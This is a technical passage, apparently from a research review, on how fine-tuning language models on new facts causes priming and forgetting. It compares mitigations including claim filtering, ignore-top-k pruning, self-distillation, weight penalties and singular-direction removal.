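KnownPatch might reduce priming less than it reduces forgetting. A training step on "The color of the sand typically is tan" lowers the logit of "vermilion" only in proportion to its probability there. If that probability is 0.003, the logit barely moves. Suppose "vermilion" had risen to 0.003 from 0.00001, and the extra training then raised "tan" from 0.5 to 0.9. All other words would share 0.1 instead of 0.5, so "vermilion" would fall to about 0.0006. The model would usually give the right answer, but "vermilion" would still be 60 times as probable as before the model learned the text. KnownPatch should reduce priming more where the keyword's probability has become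 comparable to the old answer's, because the keyword's logit then gets a larger push downward.

### Leaving unknown facts out

The simplest way to avoid spillover from a new fact is not to train on it. Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of removing all the unknown facts from their fine-tuning data. When they stopped training at peak accuracy on separate questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference, because the model trained on the full data had learned few of them by then. After 50 passes, that model had learned them all, and removing them helped a great deal.

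But a developer should not remove every fact the model is unsure of. After 50 passes, a model trained on facts it had sometimes answered correctly scored 43.2 percent on the test questions, compared with 40.0 percent for one trained only on facts it had always answered correctly and 25.8 percent for one trained only on unknown facts.

Longer texts often mix claims the model knows with claims it doesn't. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed individual claims from 3,468 training responses. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, asks the model five questions about each factual claim and samples two answers to each question. A claim counts as known if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and at most two produce a contradicting one. Another language model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little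 is left.

They also tried a method from 2025 that needs less compute and removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability. This is close to filtering by surprise. The table shows how Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on each version, performed when asked for biographies of 500 people.

| Training responses | Claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
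| Low-probability claims removed | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Removing improbable claims made the biographies more accurate with almost no loss of correct information. Recall Rewrite made them even more accurate, but the model refused half of the requests and gave only about half as many supported claims. The people it refused to write about were mostly those about whom the model trained on unchanged responses had made things up.

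In a more controlled experiment, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims among the factual claims in the training responses, keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same. When all the claims were known, 51.8 percent of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with 39.5 percent when half were known and 39.1 percent when none were. Making half the claims known therefore barely helped, whereas Dang and colleagues found that keeping some known facts protected accuracy. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the length of the answers. The model trained only on known claims also refused 214 of the 500 requests, so its higher score probably comes partly from refusing the harder ones.

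Filtering out new facts makes sense when fine-tuning is meant to teach a way of responding, but not when it is meant to teach the facts themselves. Becker and colleagues suggest adding new knowledge through continued pretraining instead, or supplying it from outside documents when the model answers. But continued pretraining alone does not prevent priming, since Sun and colleagues also found priming when they trained models on Wikipedia.

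## Changing the weight update or the loss to reduce spillover

A developer who rewrites a text must first find the words that are likely to prime. Other methods leave the text unchanged and either undo part of the weight change after training or add a penalty to the loss during training.

### Undoing the largest changes

Ignore-top-k pruning requires only a copy of the weights from before training. After training, the developer resets the k percent of parameters that changed most and keeps all the other changes:

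pruned weight = old weight + mask × (new weight − old weight)

The mask is 0 for the largest k percent of changes and 1 for the rest. Sun and colleagues applied it once, after the 20 batches.

The method was found by accident. Earlier work on merging models had shown that the largest 10 percent of a model's weight changes can be enough to preserve what it learned, so one experiment kept only the largest 15 percent. This preserved both memory and priming. Priming fell when only the next 15 percent was kept, or only the 15 percent after that. The next experiment reversed the usual approach by removing the largest changes and keeping the rest.

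Removing the top 8 percent of weight updates reduced priming scores by a median of 96 percent in PaLM-2, about 70 percent in Gemma-2b and about 50 percent in Llama-7b. Memorization scores stayed largely intact, and predictions on Wikipedia text did not get worse. These reductions match or exceed those from stepping-stone rewriting, but the researchers tested rewriting only on the strongest primers, so the figures are not directly comparable.

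Removing 4 percent reduced priming only mildly in PaLM-2, so the method seems sensitive to the cutoff. The researchers then used 8 percent for all three models, which may not be the best value for Gemma or Llama. The experiments on those two models also covered only four of the twelve keywords.

Sun and colleagues call the mechanism puzzling and suggest a link to clipping, a technique from privacy research that limits how much any one example can change a model. The way Adam works makes this link plausible. At their learning rate, 20 steps move a parameter by about 0.001 if its gradient stays the same, and usually by less if the gradient keeps changing direction. The injected text was in every batch while the other seven examples changed, so it probably caused many of the largest changes. This would explain why pruning affects the new fact, but not why it reduces priming more than memory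 of the fact.

One possible reason is that the model learned the text more thoroughly than it needed to. Once the keyword is almost certain in the text, raising its logit further barely changes the memorization score but can still increase priming. Suppose a keyword starts at a probability of 0.00001, training raises its logit by 20, and half of the rise carries over to other contexts. The keyword's probability in the text is then 0.9998. If pruning merely shrank all the logit changes by about a third, that probability would still be 0.89, but priming would fall by 96 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

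If this is the whole explanation, shrinking the entire update or stopping training earlier would work just as well as removing the largest changes. The experiment that kept only the top 15 percent of changes is some evidence against this, because priming survived even though most of the changes were discarded. Sun and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would shrink every change by the same fraction and compare the two methods at equal memorization.

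### A conflict with the 2024 experiments

A 2024 study of fabricated facts by Sun and colleagues seems to contradict this result. They isolated the weight changes from training PaLM-8B on one false fact. Setting the largest 20 percent of those changes to zero completely erased the model's recall of the keywords, while setting the smallest 90 percent to zero did not. The memory appeared to depend on the largest changes, which are the ones ignore-top-k pruning removes.

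The different cutoffs may explain part of the conflict. If the changes follow a bell curve, the largest 8 percent account for about 38 percent of the update's squared length, and the largest 20 percent for about 65 percent. The model could still recall a fact after the largest 8 percent are removed but lose it when the largest 20 percent are. The models also differed, as did the texts, since each of the 2024 facts had several keywords.

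The studies also measured memory differently. In the 2024 study, a keyword counted as recalled only if it was the model's top prediction, whereas the later memorization score is a ratio, which can stay high after recall has failed. If pruning lowered a keyword's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the score would fall only ninefold, a modest drop on a logarithmic scale, but the model would probably complete the text with another word. Researchers could check for this by counting how often the keyword is still the top prediction after cuts of 8, 12 and 20 percent.

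In a 2024 study, Sun and colleagues inserted a false fact into training at intervals ranging from about 30 to 800 steps. Every 500 steps, they kept only the largest 15 percent of the accumulated weight changes, and they pruned the total change the same way at the end. Recall of the false fact fell to nearly zero, while performance on the fine-tuning task barely declined. In the later study, however, keeping the largest 15 percent preserved the memory.

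A likely reason for the difference is how often the fact appears in training. When a fact is rare, ordinary training causes most of the largest changes, so keeping only those changes discards the fact. When the fact appears in every batch, it causes many of the largest changes. The two sources of change were also nearly separate in 2024, when the updates from the false fact and from Alpaca had a cosine similarity of 0.003. Two successive blocks of ten exposures to the fact produced updates with a similarity of 0.88.

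If this explanation is right, ignore-top-k pruning might fail on ordinary training data, where a new fact may appear only a few times. Removing the largest changes would then mostly undo other learning and leave the fact and its priming in place. The runs in which PaLM-2 saw a text once every 50 batches would be a good test of this.

Similar pruning can help after training on many facts. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on sets of factual questions and then reset the parameters that had changed most. Undoing up to 90 percent of the updates did not lower accuracy, and in some cases raised it by more than 10 percent. Accuracy had room to improve partly because more training had often made the models worse. Llama-3-8B scored almost 9 points lower after training on 1,920 questions it could not answer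 than after training on 240. These tests measured accuracy on factual questions, not priming.

### Penalizing changes in the predictions

Self-distillation works during training. The developer saves a copy of the model and adds a penalty for moving away from that copy's predictions:

loss = usual training loss + λ × divergence(saved copy's predictions, current predictions)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the whole vocabulary, averaged over the tokens in the training batch. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1. They saved the copy after one pass through known facts, when the model had learned the question format but none of the new facts. When they saved it before any fine-tuning instead, the model learned the new facts more slowly and had the lowest accuracy on old ones.

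In the main experiment, self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on other known facts from about 15 percentage points to 2. The model still learned 93.4 percent of the new facts, compared with 94.6 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit was similar in two larger models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters.

It may seem odd that a model can learn a new fact while training penalizes it for changing its predictions about that fact. The reason is that the two parts of the loss settle on a compromise. Take the earlier example in which the model gives yellow 0.73, red 0.27 and vermilion 0.002 as the color of joy. With λ = 1 and unmodified probabilities, the loss is lowest halfway between these predictions and complete certainty about vermilion:

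- vermilion: 0.50
- yellow: 0.365
- red: 0.135

Vermilion is now the most probable answer, so the model has learned the fact, but training no longer pushes it toward certainty. (Kaplan and colleagues sharpened both sets of predictions before comparing them, which moves the balance somewhat toward the new answer.)

Self-distillation should therefore also reduce priming. In the earlier worked example with an overlap of 0.5, stopping at a keyword probability of 0.5 instead of 0.99 cuts priming about tenfold.

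But the penalty is poor at detecting priming, because this divergence barely changes when a rare word becomes more probable. Self-distillation is therefore better suited to protecting old answers than to stopping rare words from becoming more probable, and Kaplan and colleagues tested it only against forgetting caused by learning many facts.

### Penalties on the weights

Kaplan and colleagues also tried LoRA and three other methods that restrict the weights instead of the predictions. Weight decay pulls all weights toward zero, and a distance penalty pulls them toward the saved copy. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes most in the parameters that seem most important for old knowledge. The table shows each method at its best setting.

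| Method | Accuracy on known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Distance penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

A stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on known facts to 86.9 percent, but the model then learned only 44.4 percent of the new ones. The comparison puts EWC at a slight disadvantage because the method normally estimates each parameter's importance from the old training data. Kaplan and colleagues did not have the pretraining data, so they used a sample of known facts.

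Their associative-memory formula offers an explanation for the gap. A training step on a new fact changes the memory matrix by an amount whose size is

η × length of (u_a − ū) × length of k

As before, *k* is the new subject's key, and *u_a* and *ū* are the vectors of the new and the expected answers. The size of the weight change does not depend on the old fact's key, so learning about Bergadena and learning about a random identifier can change the weights by the same amount, even though only Bergadena's key is close to Milan's. A penalty on that size is then the same for both, so it can protect what the model knows about Milan only by making every new fact harder to learn.

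A penalty on predictions acts on the logits, where the damage appears. It covers only the training examples, so it protects Milan indirectly, through the similarity between Milan's key and theirs, which also puts Milan at risk.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested which predictions the penalty must cover to reduce forgetting, using 10,000 facts about city-like names. When they applied it only to the 76 tokens to which the saved copy assigned the highest probability at each position, forgetting fell from about 10 percentage points to about 3. With 76 random tokens, it stayed at about 10. This supports the idea that the penalty works by preserving the balance between plausible answers rather than by restricting change in general. It also suggests that the penalty would often leave a word as improbable as vermilion unprotected.

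### Training only the attention layers

A developer who wants to teach a model a task without teaching it new facts can train only the attention layers and freeze the rest of the network. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the model learned just 1 percent of the new facts and ended with 93.1 percent accuracy on other known facts. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, the model learned 94.1 percent of the new facts and had 78.2 percent accuracy on known ones, almost the same result as training everything.

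Training smaller parts of the feed-forward layers gave results in between. With one set of matrices, the model learned 8.6 percent of the new facts and kept 91.8 percent accuracy on known ones. With another, it learned 24.2 percent and kept 88.3 percent accuracy. Unlike self-distillation, freezing therefore seems to reduce forgetting by preventing learning. The paper contradicts the results above in an appendix, where it states that training the whole attention block was not enough to prevent forgetting.

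The trade-off can still be worthwhile when the training data are meant to teach a way of responding. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 Alpaca examples and measured how often a judge model rated its responses above reference answers. They also tracked its accuracy on facts it had learned before fine-tuning.

| Training method | Preferred responses | Fall in factual accuracy from its peak |
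|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.8% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 0.9 points |

The test used only 200 instructions, so self-distillation's small advantage in preferred responses could be noise. Its advantage in factual accuracy is larger and is consistent with the main experiment.

It is unclear whether attention-only training would prevent priming. The attention layers might learn a fact from twenty exposures to one text, even though they could not learn it among 8,000 others. Palit and colleagues also found most of the common shift in the attention weights of a small transformer without feed-forward layers.

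### Removing the strongest direction of an update

Palit and colleagues designed an edit to remove the common shift. The change to a weight matrix can be split into separate patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Their edit subtracts the strongest one:

edited weights = new weights − σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ

Here σ₁ is the pattern's strength, v₁ is the input direction it responds to and u₁ is the output direction it adds. If many new facts push old representations the same way, the strongest pattern should mostly reflect that shared push. The researchers removed this pattern from the update to each of 112 matrices in OLMo 2 1B. It made up about 15 percent of the squared length of a typical update.

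| New facts | Training steps | Old facts correct, before and after the edit | New facts correct, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% → 77% | 3% → 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% → 70% | 90% → 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% → 88% | 46% → 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% → 79% | 100% → 66% |

In a control experiment, removing a random pattern of the same size from each update did not change accuracy on the old facts. This is strong evidence that the direction of the removed part matters. The ignore-top-k experiments lack this kind of control.

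After 400 steps, the edit erased more than half of what the model had learned about the invented people. It still preserved more old knowledge than stopping training early would have at the same accuracy on new facts. Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited models with equal accuracy on new facts about products. At 34 percent accuracy, the edited model answered 88 percent of the old questions correctly and the unedited model 73 percent. At 66 percent, the figures were 79 and 72 percent, so the edit's advantage was smaller once the model had learned more.

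### Do the two edits remove the same thing?

Ignore-top-k pruning and Palit and colleagues' edit both remove something large from the update and reduce spillover. Both may be removing the common shift, but no published experiment appears to have tested this.

Removing the strongest pattern and pruning could have very different effects on a single fact. In the associative-memory formula, one step on one fact changes the matrix by a single pattern, so removing the strongest pattern would erase the fact along with its priming. Pruning removes individual entries of the matrix, so it could leave part of the fact behind.

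A tiny invented example shows how. Suppose the key for the vermilion text is (3, 1) and the key for the prompt about sand is (3, −1). They share a large first component and differ in a small second one. Suppose also that vermilion's own vector is (3, 1). Ignoring the learning rate and the vectors of other words, training adds this matrix to the weights:

| | First input component | Second input component |
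|---|---|---|
| First output component | 9 | 3 |
| Second output component | 3 | 1 |

The matrix raises vermilion's logit by 100 units in the text and by 80 after the prompt about sand. Removing the matrix's strongest pattern leaves nothing of it, so both changes become 0. Setting only the largest entry, the 9, to zero weakens the memory, leaving a rise of 19 in the text, but it removes the priming, because the change after the prompt is now −1.

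This works because the largest entry depends on the component that the two contexts share. If real representations also concentrate what they share in a few large components, pruning the largest changes would reduce priming more than it reduces memory. Researchers could test this by applying both edits to the same model and measuring how much the removed parts overlap. They could also reset a random set of parameters whose changes have the same total size as the top 8 percent.

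### Fine-tuning compared with a targeted edit

Knowledge-editing methods try to limit side effects by changing only selected weights. MEMIT, for instance, adjusts a few feed-forward layers that seem to store the fact. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) compared MEMIT with ordinary fine-tuning in Llama 3, using each method to make the model stop giving a known answer, one fact at a time. It measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer to a neighboring question changed. Fine-tuning changed this log-probability 5.2 times as much as MEMIT did.

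MEMIT's narrower change did less damage to other facts, but fine-tuning suppressed the old answer more reliably. The same question can be split into tokens in more than one way, and the old answer came back for 32 percent of the alternative tokenizations after MEMIT, compared with 8 percent after fine-tuning.

The factor of 5.2 probably does not apply to a typical pair of facts, because Baser and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs whose internal representations had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also studied removing a fact, and learning a new one could have different side effects. Sun and colleagues leave editing methods to future work, so it is not known how much priming a fact inserted with MEMIT would cause.
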